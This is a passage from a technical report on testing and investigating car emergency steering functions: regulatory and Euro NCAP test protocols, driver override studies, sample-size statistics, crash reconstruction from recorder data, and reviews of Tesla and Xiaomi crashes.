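In the first three tests, the ESF must give its warning on time and keep the car in its lane. In the test with an object ahead, it must also avoid the collision or make it less severe. The manufacturer and the technical service adapt the details to the situations the ESF is designed for, and documents can cover the rest of its operating range.

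None of these tests puts an undetected obstacle in the escape path. They also don't measure the force needed to override an ESF, because the manufacturer only has to explain how the design keeps that force within 50 N. UNECE does require a force test for the Category C lane change. The driver holds the wheel firmly to keep the car straight while the system steers to change lanes, and testers record the force in both directions. But that lane change may add no more than 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration, a fifth of that in the running example, so a good result is weak evidence that a driver could override emergency steering in the same car.

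A separate annex on electronic systems requires tests in which "a declared function is overridden". It defines those systems as ones in which higher-level electronics can overrule the driver or another function. A technical service could therefore arguably meet the requirement without testing whether a driver can override the steering motor by pushing against it.

### Japan's false-reaction test

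Japan proposed the plastic sheet. UNECE documents show that it submitted a false-reaction test for ESF on 13 June 2017 and, six days later, a revised paper on where to place the sheet. In the adopted version, the sheet is less than 3 mm thick, 0.8 m wide and 2 m long, and contrasts with the colour of the road. It lies in the car's path, with enough room for the car to get around it within the lane, and the car passes the test if the ESF does nothing.

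The test is worthwhile because the driver may have to correct any needless swerve. However, one sheet represents very few of the things that might cause a false reaction. Software also does well on the test by filtering out a flat object, and the same filter might remove a plank or a piece of exhaust pipe that the car ought to avoid. A manufacturer should therefore run a second trial with a thin but dangerous object and judge the two results together.

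The rules for automatic emergency braking are broader. A United Nations (2021) amendment requires designers to minimise false warnings and prevent automatic braking when no collision is imminent, and the manufacturer must show this in a wider assessment.

### Euro NCAP's steering assessment

Euro NCAP publishes safety ratings of new cars. *Test of Emergency Steering Support Systems* (Rigling and Ellway, 2022) sets out its test for ratings from January 2023. The test covers systems that strengthen steering the driver has begun and excludes those that only steer by themselves.

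The car approaches a stationary vehicle that blocks half of its path, or a pedestrian or cyclist. One second after the collision warning, a robot turns the steering wheel at 150 degrees per second until it reaches 15 degrees, which takes a tenth of a second. The robot then releases the wheel, and the car has to complete the manoeuvre and straighten up. The car passes the test if it touches nothing and stays within the next lane, with a tolerance of 0.3 m, for two seconds after the point where it would have hit the target.

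Rigling and Ellway specify only one target and don't test whether a driver can override the system. Because the robot has released the wheel, nobody resists when the system steers back. A real driver might want to keep steering outwards to avoid something else, and would then meet resistance that this test doesn't measure. The one-second delay represents a typical driver's reaction time, so the test doesn't cover slower drivers.

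Euro NCAP's car-to-car braking protocol and its protocol for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists also have annexes on emergency steering support, and an older rating may be based on one of these. Euro NCAP reorganised its protocols for 2026 and now covers frontal collisions in a separate crash-avoidance document. An engineer preparing a car for a current rating should take the speeds and steering inputs from that document and check whether it tests if the driver can override the steering.

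### A sequence of four tests

The following sequence starts with the cheapest and safest test. If the car fails a test, there is little point in running the next one until the designers have changed the car.

| Test | Measurement | Pass criterion | What a pass leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Override force, with a steering robot | Torque, steering-wheel and road-wheel angles, the car's path | The car makes the specified correction at the design force, which is at most 50 N | Whether a person would react in time or push that hard |
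| 2. False intervention on an empty track | Sideways travel, time to the driver's first countersteer | The car stays in its lane | Whether drivers can cope with two dangers at once |
| 3. Undetected obstacle, with a trained driver | Clearance from both obstacles, any refused input, speed at impact | The car misses both wherever the calculation leaves enough time | Whether an ordinary driver would notice the obstacle |
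| 4. Undetected obstacle, with unprepared drivers | Share of drivers who succeed at the first attempt | Every driver succeeds, in a group whose size the testers fixed beforehand | Other drivers, obstacles and roads |

**Override force.** The Category C procedure is a good starting point, but drivers may do more than hold the wheel straight during a swerve. The robot should also steer back towards the original lane and, in separate runs, further away from it. It should keep pushing for at least a second, since some control laws increase the resistance over time. The specification needs to define how the car must respond as well as the force applied to the wheel. For the running example, it could require that 50 N, applied 0.3 s after the swerve begins, reduces the sideways acceleration to zero within another 0.3 s.

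GlobalAutoRegs lists a 2020 amendment that requires at least 100 readings a second in moving tests of lane keeping and lane changes. That gives about ten readings while a driver builds up torque, enough to detect a short peak unless the software smooths it out.

To test whether drivers can override a false intervention, testers command the system to swerve on an empty road. A car in the middle of its lane has only about 0.8 m of room on each side. If it swerves at 5 m/s², the driver's correction must take effect within 0.4 s to keep it in the lane, because 5 × 0.4² is 0.8. Few drivers are that quick, so a system with this swerve will probably fail unless it limits its own sideways movement. Testers should check this with a trained driver before testing other drivers.

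A test with an undetected obstacle must use an object that the driver can see but that is absent from the car's map. Testers can use something that the sensors miss, but the sensors may detect it on some runs. Putting a foam block on the track and deleting it from the car's list of objects is more repeatable. Testers must check the log to confirm that the car had no record of the object, or they may credit the driver with a correction that the car made.

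Even a trained driver will usually fail to avoid the block if it is right beside the stopped vehicle. The testers should move the block further along the escape path until the driver can reliably avoid it, and report that distance. In the earlier calculation, the distance was about 48 m from the start of the swerve. Repeating the test with emergency steering switched off shows whether the swerve made the outcome worse.

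Unprepared drivers should first spend a long time with the system working properly, as owners would, and then meet the obstacle once without warning. A second group should meet the same obstacle while steering without the automation, so that testers can tell whether the automation made it harder to avoid. The obstacle should be at a distance where the trained driver succeeded, because testers would learn nothing about drivers if it were impossible to avoid.

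### Three studies of drivers

No published study follows this whole sequence, but three have tested how drivers respond when a car steers or brakes unexpectedly.

*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of 32 drivers in a simulator built from a VW Golf on a moving platform. The car steered and controlled its own speed without a fault for 8.7 km. It then reached a bend that needed more sideways acceleration than the system could apply, and drifted over the centre line towards an oncoming car 2.75 s away. One driver had been steering manually. The other 31 all left their lane and spent an average of 1.91 s in the oncoming lane.

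Of those 31 drivers, 29 did not have their hands on the wheel. On average, drivers took 0.37 s to begin moving their hands, another 0.44 s to start steering, and another 0.65 s to reach the largest steering angle. Paula and colleagues estimate that the whole steering reaction took 1.18 to 1.74 s, compared with 0.6 to 1.2 s in manual driving, so the automation added a little over half a second. The 1.18 to 1.74 s range describes uncertainty about the averages, so some individual drivers will have taken longer than 1.74 s.

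In the second scenario, the car braked for no reason with a lorry behind it. Drivers could override the braking by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of the 32 had not done so before the car stopped. Nine did nothing, seven braked, and nine put a foot on the accelerator but didn't press it. Half of the drivers had read instructions on how to override the system, but this made no significant difference. Braking to a stop from 100 km/h takes 5.6 s at 5 m/s², the minimum deceleration the simulated system had to achieve. Drivers seem to have had time to press the accelerator but not to have thought of it as the right response.

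In *Do you trust me?*, Britten, Johns and colleagues (2023) took 36 drivers aged 30 to 75 onto a test track after about two hours on public roads. The drivers thought the car was automated, but a researcher in the back seat was secretly steering it. They did know that the researcher had a second set of controls. At 72 km/h, the vehicle in front moved aside or braked to reveal a cardboard box. The test car then braked or swerved at about 0.3 g (3 m/s²), starting 78 m from the box.

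Two of the 34 drivers with usable video (6%) intervened, one in each kind of manoeuvre. Both pressed the brake, more than two seconds after the manoeuvre began. Eleven reached for the steering wheel. With so few drivers, the true rate of intervention could be anywhere from about 1% to 20%. Britten and colleagues cite simulator studies with higher rates, including one in which over half of drivers intervened when an automated car manoeuvred to bring itself to a safe state.

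In the third study, *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues had 20 people drive a BMW without holding the wheel. They drove on motorways around Phoenix, Arizona, at roughly 105 to 113 km/h. A safety driver in the passenger seat twice made the car drift towards the hard shoulder, first with a warning and later without one. The 18 drivers with usable video started to steer 0.42 to 1.44 s after the car began to move sideways. All of them controlled both drifts, although several crossed the lane marking with one wheel.

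Drivers reacted significantly faster with the warning. The unwarned drift always came second, after they had already experienced one, so an owner might react more slowly to a first unwarned drift than the study suggests. Some drivers steered so strongly that the safety driver helped to stabilise the car. Witt and colleagues still count those cases as controlled, because the driver had reacted first and the car neither swerved nor came close to a crash.

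### Why the results differ

The studies defined success differently. In the simulator, crossing the centre line counted as a failure, but drivers on the Phoenix motorways could cross the edge marking and still succeed because the shoulder was empty. Some of the BMW drivers would have failed under the simulator's rule. The simulator study also started timing when the front wheel touched the centre line, so a driver who waited for that moment could not have stayed in the lane.

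The track study differs in a more basic way, because the car's manoeuvre was correct and drivers were right to let it continue. Of the 34 drivers, 32 did so, although some of them reached for the wheel. Designers can use this result to estimate how often drivers may interfere with a good swerve, but not to predict whether the same drivers would have stopped a bad one. Drivers who let the car continue may have trusted it, or they may not have noticed anything wrong.

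Only one of the 18 drivers in the swerve group on the track intervened, which weakens the case for ever letting a car refuse the driver's steering. That case was strongest when one driver in five wrongly opposed a correct swerve. But the swerve on the track was gentle and began nearly four seconds before the box, and the drivers had been told they did not have to watch the road or hold the wheel. In the German study by Fricke and colleagues, most drivers resisted a far more urgent intervention.

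Whether drivers can override the system also depends on the input it requires. Drivers are used to steering back into a lane, but not to pressing the accelerator to stop a car from braking. This favours letting them override a swerve by steering alone, without a button or pedal.

The driver's attention and the wheel's resistance also explain part of the difference. Witt and colleagues triggered a drift only when the driver was watching the road, and small steering inputs could override the assistance in their car. Their result is good evidence about an attentive driver with a light wheel and an empty shoulder, but weaker evidence about the running example, where the car reaches the stopped vehicle 0.89 s after it begins to swerve. The quickest BMW driver would have had about half a second left, and the slowest would already have hit something.

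The Michigan failure trials are closer to the example because the automation steered drivers into danger and left them about a second to respond. Most drivers with a stiff wheel crashed. The studies suggest that drivers can correct a slow drift but often not a sudden swerve. None of the three studies above tested drivers against a strong steering motor, so we can't tell from them how much of the difficulty comes from force.

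### How many drivers a test needs

A common criterion is that 20 out of 20 drivers tested must control the situation. It comes from the *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (advanced driver assistance systems), which car makers and suppliers developed in a European research project called RESPONSE 3. Under ISO 26262, the standard for electronic faults, the same result counts as evidence that a hazard belongs in the middle class of controllability, meaning that at least 90% of drivers can handle it.

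The reasoning works backwards from a bad design. Suppose that only 85% of drivers can control a false swerve. The chance that 20 randomly chosen drivers all succeed is:

0.85²⁰ = 0.039, or about 4%

If every driver in the test overrides the steering, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 86% of all drivers would succeed, so as many as one in seven might still fail. The result does not show that all drivers would succeed, or even the 90% that defines the ISO class.

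The same calculation gives the number of drivers needed for other targets:

| Controllability to demonstrate, at 95% confidence | Drivers needed if all succeed | Drivers needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 19 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Good designs can also fail small tests. If 95% of drivers can control the swerve, a group of 20 will include at least one failure 64% of the time. The manufacturer will then be tempted to make a minor change and test again. But a design that only 90% of drivers can control has a 12% chance of passing each time, and a 32% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Testers should set the number of drivers and define failure beforehand, and report every attempt.

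The results from the 18 drivers analysed in Phoenix support a figure of about 85%. If the safety driver's help for one of them counts as a failure, the figure drops to 76%. That decision can affect the figure more than adding several drivers to the study would.

The calculation treats each driver as one independent trial. Ten drivers who each face two false swerves count as 10 trials, not 20, because each driver's second attempt depends on the first. The calculation also assumes that the sample resembles the people who will drive the car, and volunteers for driving studies rarely do.

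### Age, strength and prior warning

Paula and colleagues chose drivers aged 24 to 46 because people aged 55 and over tend to react more slowly. This makes the results more uniform, but manufacturers also sell cars to older people. The track study had a much more representative age range, but its drivers hardly ever tried to override the car, so it provides little evidence on whether age affects their ability to do so.

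Testers should deliberately recruit weak drivers, because a random sample can easily miss them. If 5% of drivers cannot produce the override force quickly enough, a group of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. To identify weak drivers, testers should measure how hard each person can push within, say, 0.3 s, with one hand and with two. If the weakest participants can override the steering, stronger drivers should also be able to produce the force, although they may still react too late.

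Drivers react faster when they expect a failure. In a German review of 160 sources, cited by Paula and colleagues, braking reactions took about 0.7 s when drivers strongly expected to react and 1.0 to 1.5 s when the event surprised them. Even 1.0 s is longer than the entire 0.89 s in the running example. Drivers are only truly surprised the first time, so each driver can provide only one surprise result, and later trials belong in a separate analysis.

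### Simulators, tracks and public roads

A simulator is the only safe place to steer an unprepared driver towards a pedestrian or an oncoming car, but the driver knows nobody will get hurt. A simulator also cannot reproduce strong sideways acceleration for long, because its platform soon runs out of room to move. Paula and colleagues warn that steering in their simulator does not fully match steering in a real car, and they want tests in real vehicles to support their times.

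Simulator error can also make the automation look worse than it is. Britten and colleagues cite a comparison in which drivers responded faster to takeover requests in real traffic than in a simulator. A simulator used to measure override force must have a steering wheel that reproduces the resistance of the production car's wheel. A tester can check this by running the same robot test on both.

Track tests subject drivers to real forces and can use soft obstacles. Participants may still suspect that something is about to happen, especially if researchers have just taken them to an empty road. Public roads remove that suspicion but limit the test to mild errors, such as the Phoenix drifts, which always went towards a clear shoulder. A sensible programme uses the simulator for the dangerous cases, then repeats a milder version on a track with different drivers to see whether the reaction times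 agree.

### The ethics of surprise trials

Participants in a surprise trial must consent to something the researchers cannot fully describe. The researchers can still tell them that the car may move suddenly, that the system may make mistakes, and that they can stop at any time. Researchers should exclude anyone for whom a fright or a jolt would be a medical risk. An ethics committee should review what they plan to withhold, as committees did for both the simulator study and the track study.

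Participants also need an explanation straight afterwards. On the track, the researchers stopped the car and told each driver that the manoeuvre had been planned. The explanation matters even more after a simulated crash that the driver could not have prevented, because people may otherwise blame themselves or go home with a false idea of what their own car can do.

Other road users have not agreed to take part. In Phoenix, the safety driver had pedals and could reach the wheel, and triggered a drift only when no vehicles were nearby and the shoulder was clear of debris. These precautions are reasonable for a slow drift, but they would not justify commanding a 5 m/s² swerve in traffic, where the safety driver would have no more time to correct it than the participant.

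## Establishing after a crash whether the driver could have steered clear

An investigator has to compare the force the driver applied to the wheel with the car's movement, at each tenth of a second, to establish whether the driver did nothing, steered too late or tried to turn the wheel but could not. Legally required recorders capture only part of this data.

### The order of work

Recorders can overwrite data before anyone analyses it, and a remote update can change how the car behaves in later tests. The investigator should note the software version and keep the car offline until a specialist has copied its memory. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Tesla had tried 13 times in nine days to send newer software to a car that crashed in Mountain View, California, in 2018. Every attempt failed, so a test with the newer version would have examined the wrong software.

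The analysis then has five steps:

1. **Fix the timeline.** Put every source on one clock, with impact as zero, and state the error of each. An event that appears in two sources, such as the first braking, can align them. At 80 km/h, an error of 0.2 s moves the car 4.4 m.
2. **Identify which system was steering at each moment.** A system that was off at impact may still have put the car on its path a second earlier.
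3. **Recover the driver's torque and the wheel angle**, along with the motor's torque, the angle the system wanted and the angle of the road wheels.
4. **Establish what the sensors reported.** A camera image that shows an object does not prove that the software had it on its map. The investigator needs the list of objects and free space that the planner used, including anything the software dismissed.
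5. **Test the alternatives.** Calculate the car's path with an earlier input, a stronger input and a wheel that yielded at once. Also calculate what would have happened without the swerve.

Witnesses rarely settle the second and third steps. A California Highway Patrol spokesperson said officers depend on people's best recollections of a crash, according to The Columbian's *Musk backed a boast of zero self-driving Tesla crashes*.

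In the fifth step, the investigator decides when the driver should have reacted. Paula and colleagues explain that experts count from the moment the driver must have recognised the danger and allow the reaction time of an attentive driver. Any further delay counts as inattention and increases the driver's share of the fault. They put the time needed to process the information at 0.45 s on average, with nearly all values between 0.22 and 0.58 s.

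Standard reaction times come from manual driving, but drivers take longer to react when using automation. The investigator should run the calculation with reaction times for both manual and automated driving. If the crash is avoidable only with the manual times, the finding depends on the expert's choice of reaction time, and the court should know that.

### An invented timeline

This invented crash extends the running example, in which a car at 80 km/h swerves left around a stopped vehicle. A pallet that the sensors missed lies in the escape path, 40 m from where the swerve begins, and the driver must move the car another 0.9 m left to avoid it. The car does not brake. The steering motor holds the planned angle almost rigidly until the driver applies 9.5 N·m, or about 50 N at the rim, and then yields. The driver can apply at most 10 N·m.

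| Time | Car | Driver's torque | Wheel's departure from the planned angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Starts to steer left, 20 m from the stopped vehicle | None | 0° |
| 0.1 s | Motor turns the wheel quickly to the left | 2 N·m right | 1° right |
| 0.4 s | Dashcam first shows the pallet | None | 0° |
| 0.6 s | Starts to straighten | None | 0° |
| 0.9 s | Draws level with the stopped vehicle | Starts to push left | 0° |
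| 1.0 s | Still straightening | 6 N·m left | 2° left |
| 1.1 s | Still straightening | 9 N·m left | 3° left |
| 1.2 s | Motor yields | 9.5 N·m left | 3° left |
| 1.3 s | Leaves the planned path | 5 N·m left | 30° left |
| 1.8 s | Hits the pallet | 5 N·m left | 30° left |

The torque column shows that the driver responded 0.5 s after the pallet came into view. The wheel hardly moved until the 1.2 s mark, so the wheel angle alone suggests a response time of 0.8 s. The driver needed the extra 0.3 s to overcome the motor, but an expert without the torque data would probably blame the driver for reacting slowly.

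The calculation used to test the alternatives assumes that the driver's correction adds 3.35 m/s² of sideways acceleration, the average peak for unassisted drivers in the falling-box test. It also assumes that the wheel and tyres take only 0.1 s to respond, which is generous.

| What changes | Correction takes effect | Extra sideways movement by 1.8 s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3 s | 0.42 m | Hits |
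| Wheel yields at 3 N·m | 1.04 s | 0.97 m | Clears by 7 cm |
| Driver starts 0.2 s earlier | 1.1 s | 0.82 m | Hits |
| Driver starts 0.3 s earlier | 1.0 s | 1.07 m | Clears by 17 cm |
| Driver can push with 15 N·m | 1.1 s | 0.82 m | Hits |
| Driver steers at 5 m/s² once the wheel yields | 1.3 s | 0.63 m | Hits |

If the figures are exact, a lighter wheel would have prevented this crash. But if the correction had taken effect 0.05 s later, the car would have hit the pallet even with the lighter wheel. The resistance may therefore have caused the collision, and a driver of ordinary strength had almost no margin. The car may well have complied with the 50 N limit.

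### Why wheel angle is not enough

The steering wheel moves according to the sum of the torques on it. Counting all torques as positive in the same direction:

driver's torque = (wheel inertia × angular acceleration) − motor torque − torque from the road wheels

If the wheel is still, the first term is zero and the driver's torque balances the other two. A wheel that stays at the planned angle could therefore mean either that the driver is not touching it or that the driver is pushing hard against a stiff motor. Only a torque reading can distinguish the two cases.

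If the torque sensor's data are missing, the investigator may be able to calculate the driver's torque from the current in the steering motor. This requires a good estimate of the load from the tyres, so a test with an identical car on the same surface is worth doing. If the wheel gives when the driver pushes it, the investigator can also detect the push by comparing the actual steering angle with the planned one, provided the log includes the planned angle.

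A small torque reading does not reliably show whether the driver is holding the wheel. Suppose a steering wheel has an inertia of 0.04 kg·m² and the motor accelerates it at 50 rad/s². The wheel lags behind the column, so the sensor reads 0.04 × 50 = 2 N·m against the swerve even if nobody is holding the wheel. This effect alone could explain the reading at 0.1 s in the invented timeline. A driver can also rest both hands on the wheel without producing any torque, as the NTSB points out.

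In a decoupled car, the driver can turn the steering wheel freely, so its angle shows how the driver wanted to steer. The investigator also needs the angle of the road wheels to see whether the car steered that way.

### What the recorders must store

An event data recorder saves a few seconds of data around a collision. For cars that have one, Part 563 of the US federal vehicle regulations requires speed, accelerator position and brake use for the last five seconds before the crash, at two readings a second. Steering wheel angle has to meet the same standard only if the recorder stores it. In December 2024, NHTSA increased the requirement to 20 seconds at ten readings a second. It originally set a compliance date of September 2027, which may have changed since.

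UN Regulation No. 160, which covers recorders elsewhere, also requires two readings a second for steering wheel angle. According to Paula and colleagues, a revision that took effect in October 2022 means the recorder also stores what driver assistance was doing up to five seconds before the collision. That helps with the second step, though it applies only to newly produced cars. Neither rule requires the recorder to store the driver's steering torque.

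Two readings a second are too few to track a last-moment swerve. In the invented crash, a recorder working at that rate would have readings at 0.3, 0.8, 1.3 and 1.8 s. They would show only that the wheel left its planned angle between 0.8 and 1.3 s, which is consistent with almost every row in the table of alternatives. The recorder may also save nothing, because only a sharp change of speed or an airbag deployment triggers it, and hitting a pedestrian or a light load may not be enough.

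An automated lane keeping system (ALKS) needs a second device. UNECE calls it the data storage system for automated driving and defines it by its purpose, which is to show how the ALKS and the driver interacted. Paragraph 8 of Regulation No. 157 requires an entry when, among other things:

- the driver activates or deactivates the system, with the means used, such as steering;
- the system reduces or suppresses a driver's input;
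- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends;
- the car detects a collision.

The entry for suppression is the most useful item in any of these rules because it records that the car blocked an attempted override. But it need not include how hard the driver pushed, which way, or how far the wheel turned. Times need only be accurate to within one second, although entries with the same time must appear in order. In the running example, the start of the swerve, the suppression and the crash could all carry the same time. A push below the manufacturer's override threshold might leave no entry, because the system might not count it as an override.

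These duties do not apply to an Emergency Steering Function (ESF), so the investigator depends on the event data recorder and any other data the manufacturer chose to keep.

NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) covers a 2016 crash near Williston, Florida. After the crash, the board asked the US transport department to define the data that investigators need, including the frequency and duration of control actions. By 2020 the board had classed the department's response as unacceptable. It also found that most event data recorders did not record whether partial automation was engaged.

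Storage is no obstacle to recording the data. Six signals (driver torque, motor torque, planned angle, steering wheel angle, road-wheel angle and system status), recorded at two bytes each, 100 times a second for ten seconds, fill 12 kilobytes. The object map needs more room, but a buyer who specifies an ESF could reasonably demand both the signals and the map.

### Relying on the manufacturer's own data

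Many cars record far more than the law requires, but the manufacturer decides what to keep and usually has to help read it. In the Mountain View crash, the impact and fire left the steering too damaged for a proper examination, but a memory card still held nearly 15 seconds of data on speed, wheel angle and sideways acceleration. The NTSB removed Tesla as a formal party to the investigation for breaking its agreement with the board, but still depended on the company's lawyers to answer technical questions.

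Company logs can also be incomplete. Electrek describes a fatal Tesla crash in 2022 for which the direct logs were lost, and NHTSA could not confirm which assistance feature was on. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* reports that Tesla told the regulator assistance was "verified engaged" in another fatal crash, at Clute, Texas, in May 2026. No police statement had mentioned this, so an investigator should request the manufacturer's filing as well as the police file.

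Statistics built from these logs depend on how close to impact the system must have been on for a crash to count. Senator Markey's office notes that Tesla attributes a crash to Full Self-Driving (FSD), its most capable driver assistance, only if the system was on within five seconds of impact. NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. Suppose FSD enters the wrong lane, and the driver switches it off, loses control while correcting and crashes six seconds after switching it off. Only NHTSA's rule would count that crash, so Tesla's shorter window leaves out some crashes in which the driver did override the system.

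### Real crashes, sorted by the driver's input

None of the crash records, complaints and investigations below contains a verified case of a car blocking a driver's steering input. This is weak evidence that it never happens, because most recorders could not show it and all the cars were using continuous driver assistance, not emergency steering.

| Crash | Driver's account | Company's statement | Official finding | Steering input |
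|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain View, US, 2018 | None; the driver died | Supplied logs | Car steered out of its lane; driver did not correct it | None |
| Culver City, US, 2018 | Did not see the fire engine | Has since changed its hands-on warnings | Warning came 0.49 s before impact | None, on the driver's account |
| Anhui, China, 2025 | None; the driver died | Driver took over, braked and steered | None known | Made, apparently too late |
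| Brea, US, 2021 | Car "forced itself" into the wrong lane | None known on this crash | None known | Driver alleges refusal |

**No input.** In Mountain View, a Tesla Model X was following its lane at about 64 mph on Autopilot, Tesla's motorway assistance system. According to the NTSB's log, 5.9 seconds before impact it steered gently left into the paved triangle between the motorway and an exit. Two seconds later, the system no longer detected a vehicle ahead and began to accelerate towards its set speed. The car hit the already damaged crash cushion at the end of a concrete barrier at 71 mph (114 km/h), without any warning or automatic braking.

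The car detected no driver torque when it steered left, and its hands-off indication lasted until impact, so it did not refuse an attempt by the driver to steer clear. The driver's hands may have been resting on the wheel, but pushing hard against the steering motor would have produced torque. The published log of wheel angle could not have settled this, because it has only one reading a second and no torque data.

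The driver also had time to act. If the car had to move 3 m to the right to miss the barrier, this would have taken 1.3 s at 3.35 m/s². The car was fully inside the triangle 3.9 s before impact, which left the driver 2.6 s to react. The NTSB found that the system made the steering error and that the driver failed to correct it because of distraction, probably by a phone game, and overreliance on Autopilot.

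Earlier trips provide the best evidence that the wheel would have yielded to the driver. Vehicle data showed that a Tesla driver killed in a crash had previously corrected Autopilot after it steered towards the same area, according to Insurance Journal's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* (2020). Investigators should routinely look for such trips, since a later test is unlikely to provide evidence as good as a successful override in the same car at the same place.

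In Culver City, a Tesla on Autopilot accelerated towards a stopped fire engine after the vehicle ahead changed lanes. Consumer Reports says the car warned the driver 0.49 s before impact, which is less time than most drivers need to begin steering. The driver told the NTSB that he had not seen the fire engine until after the crash, so he made no input. Any response to the warning would almost certainly have come too late.

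**Input too late.** On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on a motorway in Anhui province, and all three people in it died. Xiaomi published a summary of its log, which Zhu, in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*, reproduces:

- 22:44:24: the car, which had been travelling at 116 km/h under driver assistance, warns of an obstacle and starts to slow.
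- 22:44:25: the driver takes over, with the wheel 22.06 degrees to the left and the brake pedal at 31%.
- 22:44:26: the wheel is 1.06 degrees to the right and the brake pedal at 38%.
- Between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28: the car hits the barrier, at an estimated 97 km/h.

KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* describes this as a takeover within a second and a crash three seconds later. The published times are too imprecise to support this. If each was rounded down to a whole second, the interval from warning to impact could be from just over one second to just under five.

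Whether the driver could have avoided the crash depends on whether the warning came four seconds or two seconds before impact. If the car slowed steadily between the two published speeds, a four-second interval means the barrier was about 118 m away at the warning. A driver who took one second to react and then braked at 8 m/s² would have stopped after 97 m. A two-second interval means the barrier was about 59 m away, and the same driver would still have hit it at nearly 90 km/h. The car very likely has a log in tenths of a second, which would show which interval is correct.

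The wheel angle of 22 degrees suggests that the car let the driver steer. But the summary doesn't include the driver's torque on the wheel or the car's path, and two readings a second apart cannot show what the wheel did in between. The summary is also only the company's account, and the car's owner, whose fiancée died in the crash, told a Chinese newspaper that he was sceptical of it. Shen reported in the Chinese outlet Jiemian that the authorities in Tongling had set up a special investigation team. No official result appears to be public.

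The Brea complaint is the closest match to a car overriding its driver's steering correction. The owner of a 2021 Tesla Model Y told NHTSA that on 3 November 2021, with the test version of FSD on, the car entered the wrong lane during a left turn and another car hit it. The owner said that the car gave an alert halfway through the turn and that the driver tried to turn the wheel, "but the car by itself took control" (Shepardson, *U.S. safety regulator says aware of Tesla owner complaint*).

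Even basic facts about the crash are uncertain. Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Regulators Looking into Complaint from Michigan Tesla Driver* (2021) reports that the driver was based in Brea but that the complaint did not identify where the crash happened. Drive Tesla Canada's *First Tesla FSD Beta crash reported to NHTSA* questioned whether some of the allegations were valid.

In Teslarati's *NHTSA clarifies Tesla probe on FSD Beta accident*, NHTSA said that it had contacted Tesla for information but had not opened a formal investigation at that point. Teslarati took the complaint's presence in the agency's database as confirmation that the accident happened. Electrek later wrote that the complaint could not be confirmed. The agency's statement supports neither claim. In January 2022, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied "Correct" to a post claiming that the test programme had not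 had a single accident, but his reply offered no evidence about this car.

If the crash happened as the owner described, there are at least three possible explanations. The steering motor may have been too strong for the driver to overcome. The system may have yielded at once, but too late for the driver's correction to help. Or the driver may have pushed too lightly or briefly to pass the override threshold, so the system kept steering. Torque and wheel angle data from the turn would distinguish these explanations, and Tesla may have had both.

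Other complaints from the same period suggest different explanations. The Columbian quotes a driver in Dallas who tugged the wheel because a car was in the blind spot, felt they were "fighting with the car", and hit the barriers on both sides of the road. The system may have blocked the driver's steering, but a wheel that resists and then suddenly releases would also send a car across the road. A driver in Troy, Missouri, pulled the car back from the path of an oncoming vehicle and then skidded off the road. In that account, the car responded to the driver's steering, but the correction itself went wrong.

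### What the regulators have investigated

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reported incidents, 14 of them crashes, including cars that ran red lights or changed into an oncoming lane. The agency is examining whether FSD's unexpected actions "forestall the driver's supervision" and whether drivers had enough time to respond. Some reports described little opportunity to intervene. These allegations are under review, and they concern lack of time more than resistance at the wheel.

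A second investigation concerns poor visibility. In March 2026, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that covers 3.2 million vehicles according to Claims Journal (2026). In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system either did not recognise glare or other common conditions that impaired its view, or alerted drivers only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses included further crashes in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of nine incidents. NHTSA also noted that limits in the company's data and labelling could have caused crashes to be underreported.

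NHTSA examined complaints that Teslas braked for no reason, typically losing 10 to 20 mph within three seconds. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator, and the agency identified no collisions. Most drivers in the simulator study failed to do this, but the Teslas in the complaints did not brake to a stop. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA also rejected a petition for a recall over alleged unintended acceleration, after vehicle data showed that the cars had responded appropriately to their drivers. A driver can therefore sincerely believe that the car did not respond correctly and be wrong, which is a reason to seek the data behind the Brea complaint, not to dismiss it.

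Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s for a software update. OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs Due to AI Driving Assist Safety* (2025) dates the recall to September 2025, and S&P Global's *Xiaomi EV recalls SU7 EVs due to driver assistance software flaws* attributes it to software that might not handle extreme scenarios effectively. That reason does not establish what caused the Anhui crash or identify a defect in overriding the steering.

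A steering wheel can also become heavy for reasons unrelated to automation. In February 2025, Tesla recalled about 376,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars in the United States because their power steering assistance could fail. A driver in such a car might truthfully report that the wheel resisted. The investigator should check for fault codes and open recalls before attributing the resistance to automated steering.
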